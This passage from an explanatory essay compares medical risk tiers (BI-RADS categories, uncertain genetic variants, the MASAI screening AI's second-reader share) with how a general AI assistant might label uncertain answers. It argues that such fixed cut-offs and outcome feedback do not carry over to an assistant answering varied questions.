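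Category 4 and the uncertain class both cover a very wide range of probabilities, but a woman in category 4 has a biopsy and usually knows the result within weeks. For an uncertain variant, there is often no test that would settle the question, and the patient has to wait for other people's data. A wide "check" tier is therefore acceptable if the user has a check to carry out. If there isn't one, "check" only means that the answer is unknown, and the user needs the probability or a finer tier to decide what to do in the meantime.

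### What a general assistant can't copy

Each of these systems is used for one kind of question. BI-RADS categories always concern breast cancer, and missing a cancer does similar enough harm from one woman to the next that a fixed cut-off can work. The uncertain class in genetics shows the difficulty of using a single set of cut-offs for decisions as different as a scan and an operation. A general assistant supports a much wider range of decisions, since the same person may ask it about a film, a lease and a drug dose.

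MASAI's method of sending a set share of cases to a second reader depends on a steady mix of cases. The vendor's preset share was off by more than a quarter in a new population, even though every case was a mammogram. If a general assistant told users to check the least certain tenth of its answers, they would check more than they needed to when the questions were easy and miss errors when they were hard.

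Breast screening programmes also learn from biopsies and cancer registries whether their assessments were right. The developer of an AI assistant rarely learns whether an answer was right, for example whether a notice period was 60 days as the assistant said. Without outcome data, nobody could have discovered that category 4A contains more cancers than it should, or that uncertain variants rated "low" almost never turn out to be dangerous.

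Most of the radiologists in MASAI read more than 5,000 examinations a year, so they had many chances to learn how well a score of 10 predicted cancer. A tenant who asks an AI assistant about a lease may see its "check" label on a legal question only once.
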